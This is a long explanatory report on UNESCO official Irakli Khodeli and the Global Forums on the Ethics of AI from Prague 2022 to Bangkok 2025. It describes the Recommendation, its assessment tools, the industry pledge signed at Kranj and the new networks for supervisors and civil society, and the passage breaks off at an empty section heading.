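# Irakli Khodeli at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI

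## Khodeli's job, the Recommendation and the forum

Irakli Khodeli is an official at UNESCO, the Paris-based UN agency for education, science and culture. He leads the team that helps governments apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), a non-binding text that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Since 2022, UNESCO and host countries have held four Global Forums on the Ethics of AI to discuss how that work is going, in Prague, Kranj (Slovenia), Bangkok and Riyadh.

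MWC Barcelona's *Irakli Khodeli*, an undated speaker biography from the mobile industry's trade fair, outlines his career. He has worked for UNESCO since 2006. From 2015 to 2020 he headed the Social and Human Sciences Unit at its regional science bureau in Jakarta, where he worked with governments and civil society in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Brunei and Timor-Leste on matters such as social inclusion and bioethics. In 2020 he returned to Paris to work on the Recommendation, first on its drafting and adoption and then on its use by governments. The biography lists him as Head of the Ethics of AI Unit. A 2023 biography in *WSIS Action Lines C10*, a conference page of the International Telecommunication Union, gives 2014 as the year he started in Jakarta.

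It is less clear what post he held at each forum. The 2023 biography, the closest in time to the Prague meeting of December 2022, does not call him head of unit. It says he coordinates the application of UNESCO's ethics texts around the world, including those on neurotechnology and climate engineering as well as AI. At Kranj, in February 2024, UNESCO launched AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a pool of specialists who advise governments on request, and ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists Khodeli as its contact. Three months later, *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*, on the Indonesian election website Rumah Pemilu, still called him head of the Jakarta unit. That is probably a mistake, since both biographies have him leaving Jakarta in 2020. The title of unit head fits the Bangkok and Riyadh forums best, but the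 biography that gives it is undated, so it doesn't show when he took over.

Khodeli worked on the Recommendation before states adopted it, and his job is to get them to use it, so he is well informed about it but also has a stake in it.

### What the Recommendation contains

According to Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, UNESCO's Director-General convened a group of experts to prepare the draft Recommendation, which then went to a committee of technical and legal experts. The work took two years. UNESCO records that the General Conference, its assembly of member states, adopted the Recommendation by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote. GOV.SI's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*, a Slovenian government report on the Kranj forum, estimates the Recommendation's length at roughly 50 pages.

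The text begins with four broad values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. Ten principles follow:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy, including the protection of personal data
- human oversight of AI systems
- transparency about how systems work and reach their results
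- responsibility and accountability
- public understanding of AI
- governance that involves many stakeholders and adapts over time

Under the principle of proportionality, anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim and the context, does not violate human rights, and has rigorous foundations. A human should have the final say where a decision may be irreversible or a matter of life and death.

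The longest part of the Recommendation sets out how governments should apply its principles in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. The scope is deliberately wide. The Recommendation does not adopt a single definition of AI. It covers systems that process data in a way resembling intelligent behaviour, from research to disassembly.

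Gabriela Ramos, then the UNESCO assistant director-general responsible for the programme, wrote in the foreword to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) that industry self-regulation had been the norm and was insufficient. The Recommendation is addressed to governments for that reason.

### What "non-binding" means

No state breaks international law by ignoring the Recommendation. Governments neither signed nor ratified it, although UNESCO's manual loosely refers to 193 states having "signed". Digital Watch, in *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI*, reported explicit bans on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and on mass surveillance, but the Recommendation's wording is only that AI systems "should not" serve those purposes. A government that runs a mass surveillance system is going against a standard it accepted, but UNESCO cannot stop it.

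The firm duties come from UNESCO's constitution and are procedural. Members must put each recommendation before their competent national authorities and report to UNESCO on what they have done about it, but they are free to do very little. The Recommendation also has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation, under which states should track their own policies with UNESCO's help.

Accounts of the forums give the number of states involved as either 193 or 194. UNESCO had 193 members when they adopted the Recommendation in 2021, and 194 after the United States, which had left at the end of 2018, rejoined in July 2023. For the later forums, 194 is the number of members and not a count of attendance, since Riyadh Daily's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026) announced participation from 194 countries before the meeting had begun. The number may change, because the United States announced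 in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

The Recommendation tasked UNESCO with developing two tools, and UNESCO launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022. According to a UNESCO flyer, rules for every aspect of AI would stifle innovation, and harm can arise at any stage of a system's life, so governments need ways to look for problems as they go. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to assess a whole country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) to assess a single AI system.

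At the start of a readiness assessment, UNESCO seeks support from senior government figures, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO's regional staff, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's help. The process includes a launch event with training, a workshop midway to deal with missing information, and another at the end where a wider group comments on a draft. UNESCO offers this sequence as an example, and countries adapt it to their circumstances and budget.

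In Latin America, public officials fill in the questionnaire and the organisers add what they learn from companies and civil society in workshops, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a regional AI index. Much of the evidence about a government therefore comes from people who work for it, which is sensible for finding out where a ministry needs help but a weakness if anyone later uses the answers as proof of progress.

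The questionnaire opens with some general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them for a public service. The rest covers five dimensions:

- **Legal:** whether there is a national AI strategy with a budget and a plan behind it, what the law says on data protection and on buying AI for the public sector, and whether courts or regulators can demand information about how a system works.
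- **Social and cultural:** gaps in internet use between men and women or town and country, public trust, health, the environment, and whether there is material online for training AI in indigenous languages.
- **Scientific and educational:** research spending, publications, degree courses and teaching on AI ethics. One indicator is the number of "grandmasters" per head on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.
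- **Economic:** demand for AI skills, business investment, high-tech exports, and any strategy for AI's effects on jobs.
- **Technical and infrastructural:** access to electricity and the internet, the distance to the nearest data centre, the quality of official statistics.

Many of the numbers come from public datasets. The other questions mostly follow a pattern, which Khodeli described in May 2024 at the Jakarta event that opened Indonesia's use of the tool. In his example, data protection, the team first checks whether the country has a law or, if not, whether one is on the way. It then considers how well the law protects people and gives them control over their data. A representative of Indonesia's communications ministry said at the same event that the ministry would take the RAM into account in its AI policy, Rumah Pemilu reported.

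The follow-up questions are more demanding. The team repeatedly has to say whether anyone has assessed the efficacy of a law or policy, and to supply the document. But the answers still concern policies more than their effects. For example, in the social and cultural dimension, the team says whether the country has any policy for AI's impact on the environment and, if so, whether it specifically considers land and water use. A country could answer yes without anyone having measured how much water its data centres draw.

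The assessment produces a country report, which sets out where the country stands on each dimension, and a roadmap of institutions and rules to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report on its online Observatory. The method does not rank countries, but it allows comparisons on particular topics so that countries can learn from each other. A government can repeat the assessment later, which could show how far it has moved along its roadmap since the first report.

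### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO designed its other tool, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), mainly for officials who buy AI systems. Ramos noted in the foreword that purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms get into sensitive public services. Companies and public bodies that build their own systems can also use it.

The assessment should begin at the design stage, before the purchase. The team first describes the system, its purpose and its users, then has to justify using AI at all. It states whether it considered a simpler algorithm or a way to reach the same goal without one, and whether somebody else could adapt the system for social scoring or mass surveillance. The team also records who has final authority over the project and plans how to consult the people the system will affect, including those with the least power to influence it.

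It then covers the Recommendation's principles. Each has questions about safeguards, such as whether the developers tested the algorithm on different groups of people and found differences in accuracy, or how the team would know if someone had tampered with the training data. The team then lists likely benefits and harms, and grades each harm by its gravity, from moderate to catastrophic, its likelihood, the number of people it would reach and how far it could be put right. The team must also name the extreme cases that would justify switching the system off at once.

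UNESCO acknowledges that an official buying a finished product often cannot answer these questions. It therefore lets the buyer put them to the bidders, and the answers help decide who wins the contract and what goes into it. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to disclose information, but a buyer without the expertise to check the answers depends on the supplier's account.

The team should revisit the assessment regularly once the system is running. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the completed form but cannot require them to. UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, have tried the method on public and private institutions across Latin America, as described in Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*.

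### Why there is a forum

The Recommendation has no inspectors to check whether countries follow it and no tribunal to hear complaints. Progress depends on governments reporting what they have done, copying what works elsewhere and perhaps not wanting to look idle in front of their peers. The Global Forum gives them an occasion to compare their work. Its stated purpose is to advance the use of the Recommendation in all member states by letting them exchange experience on policies, regulation and institutions, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Union has helped to pay for it since 2024. Companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside ministers, and UNESCO uses the meetings to launch initiatives, including the two international networks it announced in Bangkok.

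UNESCO also uses the forum to review progress on the Recommendation. The Bangkok meeting was to assess progress since 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025* (2025). For the Riyadh meeting, five years after the Recommendation was adopted, the organisers invited researchers to examine critically how countries had put it into practice. The invitation appeared in *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), a call for papers from IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices. Including researchers is useful because most of the other speakers are reporting on their own work. The theme of the Prague meeting is taken from the European Commission's event notice, *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

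| Forum | Date | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Prague, Czech Republic | 13 December 2022 | Ensuring inclusion in the AI world |
| Kranj, Slovenia | 5–6 February 2024 | Changing the landscape of AI governance |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 24–27 June 2025 | Ethical governance of AI in motion |
| Riyadh, Saudi Arabia | 14–17 September 2026 | Five years of the Recommendation (theme of the research workshop) |

Accounts of the meetings differ slightly. Delegates to the 2024 forum met at the Brdo congress centre near Kranj, though some accounts place the forum in Ljubljana, the Slovenian capital. The Riyadh programme began with the research workshop on Monday 14 September, but the opening ceremony was on Tuesday, the date given in Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

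## Prague 2022 and Kranj 2024: from a new text to first results

UNESCO had drawn up most of its plans for the Recommendation within six months of its adoption. In *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a slide presentation from 25 May 2022, Squicciarini (2022) listed the RAM and the EIA among the ways UNESCO would help governments. The slides also listed an observatory, the Global Forum, a network called Women4EthicalAI and a pool of "AI experts without borders", but included no dates or budgets.

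UNESCO launched the two tools seven months later in Prague, and the Observatory and the pool of experts 21 months later in Kranj. The list did not include the agreement with technology companies that became the best-known result of Kranj, or the two networks that UNESCO launched in Bangkok.

### Prague

The Prague forum, on 13 December 2022, was the first international meeting of ministers on the Recommendation since its adoption. The Czech government hosted it while holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Jan Lipavský, the Czech foreign minister, opened it with Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, and Mario Nava of the European Commission. Gabriela Ramos and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, then gave keynotes before a session for ministers, according to Inria Chile, the Chilean branch of a French research institute.

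The theme was inclusion. *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a blog post by GoodAI, an AI company whose chief executive took part, describes parallel sessions on gender equality, environmental protection, impact assessment, countries' preparedness, transparency and non-discrimination, with speakers from regions including Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and Asia. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, joined a panel on discrimination, where it planned to draw on its research into biased algorithms. The governments were less varied. Inria Chile names 13 that sent representatives, eight of them European and none African.

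According to Digitalna koalicija, a Croatian digital skills coalition, the forum reviewed what countries were doing to promote ethical AI. There was little progress to report yet, since no country could have completed an assessment with a tool that UNESCO was launching that day. At a round table on the EIA, Nayat Sánchez-Pi, the head of Inria Chile, argued that developers should evaluate the ethics of a system throughout its development rather than separately at the end.

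Sánchez-Pi wanted to build the checks into software that developers already use, such as scikit-learn, a free library for machine learning. Many of its users are not experts and would benefit from automatic safeguards. She also called for more use of formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software has certain properties. The EIA partly meets her objection because it starts at the design stage, but it is still a form, and it doesn't protect developers who never open it. But safeguards in a software library can't settle whether a welfare office should use AI in the first place, which is one of the questions in the EIA.

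The published accounts of the Prague forum do not name Khodeli among the speakers or quote him.

### What governments reported at Kranj

The Kranj forum, on 5 and 6 February 2024, was larger, with more than 600 participants from almost 70 countries, according to GOV.SI's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By then about 50 countries were using the RAM. The Slovenian government expected another 150 to join soon, but the total of about 200 would have exceeded the number of UNESCO members.

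The first morning was for progress reports. Vilas Dhar, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, moderated a panel with representatives of nine countries: Senegal, Chile, Vietnam, Jamaica, Oman, the United States, Estonia, Greece and Mexico. Antonio Zappulla, chief executive of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, moderated a second panel, with Gabon, Uruguay, the Dominican Republic, Lithuania, Romania, the Maldives and Mexico again. With so many countries in one morning, each speaker had time for only a brief outline.

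Jamaica's representative, Dana Morris Dixon of the prime minister's office, spoke about involving young people. Three members of the country's working group on AI were under 30. In Romania, companies could also consult the AI adviser in the prime minister's office, so the government heard about their needs directly. Both arrangements seem sensible, but they concern who advises the government. GOV.SI did not report any decision that had changed as a result of either.

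Chile had more progress to report, and its science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, described it in UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers*, a set of interviews recorded shortly after the forum. The government had issued instructions to its agencies on using AI responsibly, and Etcheverry hoped to present a bill to Congress in March. The agency that pays social benefits had built a model to predict who was least likely to claim the benefits they were entitled to. The agency then sent staff to visit those people and explain their rights.

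This is a good example of what the Recommendation asks for, since the model serves people the state tends to miss and a person still contacts them. But Etcheverry did not say how many people went on to claim, or how often the model picked the wrong households. It is also hard to tell how much of this was due to UNESCO. She credited the Recommendation with helping Chile think critically about AI and its regulation, but also said that the country already had research centres and government expertise when ChatGPT appeared.

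Khodeli's part in the programme is unclear. UN News counted him among the forum's participants, but the Slovenian government's reports on both days name many moderators and speakers without mentioning him. UN News also called him head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit, so he probably already held that post in February 2024, well before Bangkok.

### The Observatory

On the first afternoon, Ramos presented the Observatory with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Reinhard Scholl of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. The three organisations had developed it jointly, with support from the Patrick McGovern Foundation, according to *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory* from Queen Mary University of London, where Leslie is also a professor.

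The Observatory is a website where governments can publish detailed information on how prepared they are for AI, alongside research and examples of good practice. Leslie hoped it would bring in people left out of the international discussion so far, and that making good practice visible would help others adopt it. The first four countries to share their information were Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco. This fits Leslie's aim, since none of them is among the rich countries that dominate AI development. But they were only four of the roughly 50 countries using the RAM, and the Slovenian government's report still described the Observatory as something UNESCO was setting up.

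When a country publishes its assessment, outsiders such as researchers and journalists can compare a minister's speech with the country's own account of its laws and institutions. Otherwise, they can judge its progress only by what its representative says on a panel, and governments with embarrassing results have the least reason to publish.

Leslie was also to play a leading role in AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a pool of advisers meant to serve governments whatever their resources. Khodeli was the pool's contact.

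### The eight-company pledge

Eight organisations signed an agreement with UNESCO at Kranj: Microsoft, Mastercard, Lenovo, Salesforce, Telefónica, LG AI Research, INNIT and the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators. *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024), from the Slovenian Press Agency (STA), dates the signing to Tuesday 6 February, while *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024), from Arab News, dates it to Monday. Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the leading AI model developers at the time, did not sign.

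The agreement runs to two pages, and Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics* gives a close account of it. The companies acknowledged that AI could widen inequality, spread disinformation, enable fraud and cyber-attacks, and erode democratic norms. They agreed on several points about how to respond:

- Companies share the duty to respect human rights when they design, develop, buy, sell or use AI.
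- They must look for the harmful effects of AI and act to prevent, reduce or remedy them, in line with domestic law. The text calls this "an ethical minimum".
- Testing a system before release is essential but insufficient, because updates and further training can change it. Companies therefore need to keep assessing the risks after release.

The point about testing after release is the most useful one, because a company that checked a model only once could miss faults that a later update introduced. But the text doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk or specify which tests to run. The companies' specific commitment is to "collaborate with UNESCO" on ethical and responsible AI, which would be hard to break.

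UNESCO used stronger terms in *AI Ethics*, its press release on the signing, which says the agreement "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights. Yet neither the press release nor Media Rights Agenda's account mentions an inspector, a duty to report or a penalty. The press release does mention the Business Council for Ethics of AI, a group of companies that works with UNESCO. Its chairs were Microsoft and Telefónica, both signatories, and its tasks included helping to design the EIA and contributing to regional regulation. Companies know their own systems best, so their help with the EIA is useful, but they also have an interest in keeping it easy to pass.

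UN News asked Mary Snapp, a Microsoft vice president, what signing meant in practice. She described the company's office of responsible AI, which dates from 2019, and its red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harmful things so that the company can fix the weaknesses. She said Microsoft wanted to share principles with its competitors, but not necessarily the details of how its technology works. These are real safeguards, but the office was already five years old, and Snapp did not name anything Microsoft would do differently because of the pledge.

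The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses large companies, found that technology companies which claimed to assess their effects on human rights rarely disclosed the results or even which groups of people they had considered. The only assessment that came close to meeting the Alliance's criteria was one Microsoft had commissioned on technologies licensed to law enforcement agencies. This is to Microsoft's credit, although the assessment covers one area of its business and has no evident link to the Kranj agreement.

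In 2024, Zappulla's foundation and UNESCO launched the AI Company Data Initiative to collect information on companies in general. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) presents the first results. The project used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies for explicit statements about how they govern AI. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. About 72% did not report any AI impact assessment, and 7% reported one on human rights.

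The figures measure disclosure, so a company that tests its systems carefully but publishes nothing about it looks the same as one that does no testing. They also do not show whether the eight signatories kept their commitments, because the findings are aggregates. Telefónica is named, but in case studies chosen as examples of good practice.

Among companies that followed a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, a binding law, although nearly half of those were based outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO concluded that companies are much more likely to follow a framework if the law requires it. This is awkward for UNESCO, because its Recommendation is voluntary and its agreement with the eight companies has no visible means of enforcement.

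### Khodeli on the digital divide

The UN News interview is the clearest record of Khodeli's own views from this period. He said a big part of the Recommendation was about tackling the digital divide, the gap in access to digital technology. UNESCO is based on the idea that the fruits of science should be "equitably divided amongst all peoples", and he thought this applied to AI because it could do so much for social and economic development. He therefore said the discussion about how the world governs AI should include countries of the global south, at their different stages of development, rather than focus only on the advanced countries whose companies wield the tools.

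Khodeli's argument starts with who benefits from AI and ends with who gets to discuss the rules. These are different questions, because a country could have a seat at every forum and still lack data centres, or benefit from cheap foreign AI systems without any say in the rules. He probably assumes that rich countries won't write rules that spread the benefits unless poorer countries take part in the discussions. That is plausible, but he did not state this assumption explicitly in the interview.

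The other international text discussed at Kranj gives him some support. In *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Pejčinović Burić (2024) described an AI treaty under negotiation at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation she then led. Unlike UNESCO's Recommendation, the treaty would be legally binding on countries that ratified it. Any country could eventually join, but the Council's 46 members, the EU and a group of other states were negotiating the text. She named five Latin American countries in that group and no African ones. The Recommendation has far broader backing, though that was easier to get because it has no legal force.

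Other speakers at Kranj were more concerned with who owns the technology. Squicciarini, who had warned in her 2022 slides that AI was "in the hands of few", moderated a panel on the second day and asked what could be done about the unequal distribution of resources and the large sums private companies earn from collecting data. GOV.SI's *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle* records the answers.

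Renata Vicentini Mielli of Brazil's science ministry said that the big digital platforms had sped up the concentration of resources in a few hands. She wanted countries to invest in data centres to keep control of their own data, especially in health, education, research and security. Inma Martinez of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, said that companies had been collecting data for more than twenty years without regulation. Universities could not compete with them, she said, so governments should pay for universities and research institutes to develop AI too.

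Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said AI was doing practically nothing about poverty, hunger or access to water, because there was little profit in it. This was a harder problem for Khodeli's case. If Zeng was right, wider participation in governance talks would not be enough, because a company with no commercial reason to work on clean water would still have none unless somebody paid for the work or changed the incentives.

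Fadi Daou of Globethics, an ethics organisation in Geneva, made a similar point about governance. According to Globethics' *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (2024), he objected that it concentrated on regulation and managing risk, when it should mainly be about setting a strategy and raising resources for inclusive innovation. He invited others to help secure investment funds for projects that use AI to narrow gaps within and between societies. Daou was there to present his organisation's own report on inclusive AI, so he had a programme to promote. But his description of the priorities was fair, since a main outcome of the forum was its emphasis on stronger national regulation and institutions, according to UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

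Daou probably drew too sharp a line between regulation and resources. On Squicciarini's panel, Matjaž Gruden of the Council of Europe suggested that established rules against monopolies could also apply to AI, and such rules can affect who makes the money. Mielli's idea of control over national data depends on law as well as data centres. If poorer countries help to write rules about competition and data, as Khodeli wants, they may gain resources as well as a voice.

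They would still need money for the data centres and the research. UN News notes that the Recommendation includes guidance on directing public and private funds to programmes that benefit society, a principle Daou shares. At Kranj, however, UNESCO launched a website, a pool of advisers and an agreement with companies. The advisers could help a government plan a data centre but not pay for one, and Khodeli did not say in the interview where the money should come from.

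## Bangkok 2025: "action and impact"

The third Global Forum met in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, the first time UNESCO had held it in Asia and the Pacific. Six months earlier the organisers expected over 800 participants, according to The Story Thailand's *Thailand to host first UNESCO AI Ethics Forum in 2025* (2024). More came, but the figures differ. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* (2025) gives over 1,200 people from 88 countries, while ACN Newswire (2025) gives over 1,000 from more than 100. The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, also gives more than 1,000. It adds that 35 government ministers attended and that participants came mainly from Asia and the Pacific, Africa and Latin America.

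### Khodeli's part in the forum

There is almost no record of what Khodeli said on stage. BRIDGES's *Enabling Ethical AI for Present and Future Generations* (2025) lists him as a speaker at a side event on AI and global insecurity. BRIDGES, a coalition linked to UNESCO's social science programme, ran the event on 23 June, the day before the forum began, with Globethics, Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and other partners. *From Dialogue to Action* (Sellick, 2025) describes speakers from 14 countries discussing AI alongside climate change, biodiversity loss and political instability, but does not quote Khodeli.

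The organisers drew on this event and a second one to write BRIDGES's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures* (2025), a statement with 14 priorities. The statement is relevant to Khodeli's work because the organisers promised to explore how these priorities could help UNESCO refine the RAM, though they committed to nothing firmer. One priority is that AI should contribute to a net zero carbon, water and ecological footprint, which is far more demanding than the RAM's question about land and water use. Khodeli is not among the eight drafters Sellick names.

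He had also joined a panel on the RAM at the press event in December 2024, but The Story Thailand reported only the topic, not what he said. His arguments from 2025 come from two newspaper interviews. He gave one to the South China Morning Post on Thursday 26 June. UNESCO paid for the newspaper's trip, which might have encouraged friendly coverage, but the newspaper reported frankly on who stayed away.

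Khodeli gave the other interview to the Bangkok Post. *UNESCO*, an article on the Thai news site The Thaiger, summarises it. The summary quotes him directly only twice. It attributes some of the other arguments to UNESCO and the rest to no one, so they may be paraphrases of his views or the organisation's general position.

### Action instead of more principles

Khodeli said attention should shift away from ethical principles and frameworks "because we already have one", and added, "We need action and impact."

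Khodeli's reasoning is that UNESCO's member states have already accepted the Recommendation. Another set of principles would take years to negotiate and would probably repeat much of it, and officials would still lack the staff and methods to apply either. Khodeli helped produce the existing text, so he was unlikely to call for a different one. But he was right that a ministry that has done nothing with the Recommendation does not need a longer document.

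Zeng Yi, who had spoken at Kranj and was now also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was more pessimistic. He told a panel in Bangkok that countries could agree fairly easily on terms such as transparency but found it much harder to put them into practice. For example, two governments might both endorse transparency, but one might require banks to explain each loan that an AI system refuses, while the other requires them only to disclose that they use AI.

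This supports Khodeli's call for action but also makes the task harder than he suggested. If the principles are vague enough for everyone to accept, governments will have to argue about them again whenever an official decides what one requires. Many of those officials work for supervisory authorities, the public bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the rules. In Bangkok, UNESCO launched a network for these authorities.

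### The supervisors' network

Azoulay announced the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities in her address to the forum. The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics* reports that she described it as a central platform to help policymakers and regulators develop "effective and coherent" AI policies, and said its regional launch would follow the next day. The network already had members by then. Luxembourg's data protection authority sent its head of AI to a closed session on 24 June, where members discussed the network's priorities and the organisers explained the benefits of joining (CNPD, 2025).

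The network grew out of work in Europe. In October 2023, The Next Web (2023) reported on a new project in which UNESCO would study how countries supervised AI, in Europe and beyond, then offer recommendations and training to European authorities. UNESCO's partner was the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), and the European Union funded the project. Its main purpose was to prepare authorities for their duties under the EU's AI Act.

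As part of this project, UNESCO held an expert roundtable at its Paris headquarters on 28 May 2025, four weeks before the Bangkok forum. The programme, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), lists Khodeli and his colleague Angelica Fernandez as chairs of the closing session. They were to present the day's main findings for the experts to discuss and validate, and the results were to feed into the project's final products. Earlier sessions covered how to organise an authority, how authorities in different sectors can work together, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under a regulator's supervision. Brazil's data protection authority was the only public authority from outside Europe on the programme.

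Papers by several of the participants appeared that November in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025). Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that supervisors need new methods. Regulators of aircraft or nuclear plants can set a measurable safety goal and trace how each part works. An AI system's behaviour, however, depends on its training data and on how people use it, and may change over time, so a single inspection is not enough. He suggests that countries new to the work start by naming officials to lead it and building an organised library of past cases.

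Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, has the most specific ideas for the network:

- Authorities would share reports of incidents. If a credit-scoring system in one country put certain groups at a disadvantage, supervisors elsewhere could check similar systems before anyone complained.
- UNESCO would keep a map of which body supervises AI in each country, and in which sectors.
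- An annual survey would record how many investigations each authority had carried out and how many staff it had working on AI.

The survey would be especially useful for Khodeli's purposes because a count of investigations, unlike a list of policies, is evidence of action. Rotenberg admits that authorities cannot freely share trade secrets or details of open investigations, and suggests anonymous summaries instead.

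These were one expert's proposals, and the network's own plans were less definite. The network first met in Paris, according to an undated report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Members reviewed the terms of reference, training materials and proposed work plans, and the RDI proposed a plan for sub-groups. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority joined at around the same time. It also took part in a Paris roundtable on supervision, where participants tried out supervisors' tools in workshops and discussed how to audit algorithms, Okaz reported in another undated article. That is closer to the practical help Khodeli called for, though Okaz did not say what any authority did with it afterwards.

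The network is open to bodies responsible for AI regulation, data protection, digital governance, cybersecurity or the oversight of innovation, according to *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a UNESCO article republished by SUFE, a Shanghai university. The article covers an information session in Gabon on 31 March 2026, part of a drive to recruit more African members. A UNESCO official there said Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join, which means the network still had no members from that large part of the continent nine months after its launch.

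Members are also limited in what they can learn from each other. Authorities in the EU have a binding AI law to enforce. An authority in a country without one can copy their methods for auditing an algorithm, but may have no power to demand access to it or to fine the company that runs it. Only its own parliament or government can give it those powers.

### The civil society network

UNESCO launched its second network on 26 June, in a plenary session on amplifying the voices of civil society and universities. Globethics (2025), a founding member, calls it the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy ("CSO" stands for civil society organisation). Globethics' executive director, Fadi Daou, took part in the launch.

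According to The Thaiger, the reasoning behind the network is that AI policies work better when many kinds of people help shape them, including women, ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and young people. The network is meant to bring their organisations into discussions about AI through training, exchanges of experience and coaching in advocacy. This would help the RAM in particular, since an outside group may know about harms that a ministry has missed or would prefer to leave out.

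Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, a South African non-profit, said in Bangkok that many civil society groups had been short of money since President Trump shut down the US Agency for International Development. Advocacy training is of little use to a group that can no longer pay someone to attend. The Thaiger's list of what the network would provide does not include grants. If members have to cover their own costs, the best-funded organisations will probably do most of the talking, and those are unlikely to be the small groups for minorities and disabled people whose views the network was set up to include.

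### Thailand's AI Governance Practice Centre

Khodeli's example of government action came from the host, Thailand. He told the Bangkok Post that the AI Governance Practice Centre showed Thailand's commitment to AI, and The Thaiger reported that UNESCO saw the centre as a regional hub for training. According to a Thai press release from IPST (2025), a state institute for science teaching, the centre would train people, run certification programmes and carry out research.

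The AI ethics centre was at a very early stage. On 24 June the deputy prime minister, Prasert Chantararuangthong, "formally proposed" it to other ministers, according to The Reporter Asia's *Thailand Proposes Regional AI Governance Hub at UNESCO Forum* (2025). The next day the prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, announced its establishment, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). But on 26 June Tortermvasana and Leesa-nguansuk (2025) wrote in *Thailand to invest $15.4bn into AI* that the government and UNESCO planned to develop it.

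The centre therefore showed what Thailand intended, and Khodeli was generous to treat it as proof of commitment. He had reasons to be generous, since UNESCO was a partner in the plan and a guest of the Thai government. For the centre to become a regional hub, Thailand's neighbours would have to send their officials to it and accept its certificates.

### "Governance rather than regulation"

The Thaiger attributes this phrase to UNESCO, but it fits what Khodeli said in the same interview. He pointed out that most investment in AI is for commercial purposes, although AI could bring significant advances in medicine, agriculture and urban planning. Rules that stop a company from selling a biased diagnostic tool can't make anyone build a tool for a disease that mainly affects poor people. Governments need to invest or offer incentives for that, and "governance" in UNESCO's sense includes both.

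This goes further than his interview after Kranj, in which he called for sharing the benefits of AI but did not say who would pay. It also addresses Zeng's complaint at Kranj about unprofitable work, since the state can fund work that the market does not. But many countries that most need AI for farming or health cannot afford the $15.4 billion that Thailand announced for AI infrastructure by 2027.

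The wording is unfortunate because "rather than" suggests a choice between governance and regulation. A government under pressure from technology companies could quote it as a reason not to pass a law. "Governance as well as regulation" would have been a better slogan. The Thaiger explains that governance extends beyond regulation, which means it still includes rules, and UNESCO would be unlikely to set up a network of supervisors if it opposed supervision.

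### Pooling computing power, data and policy

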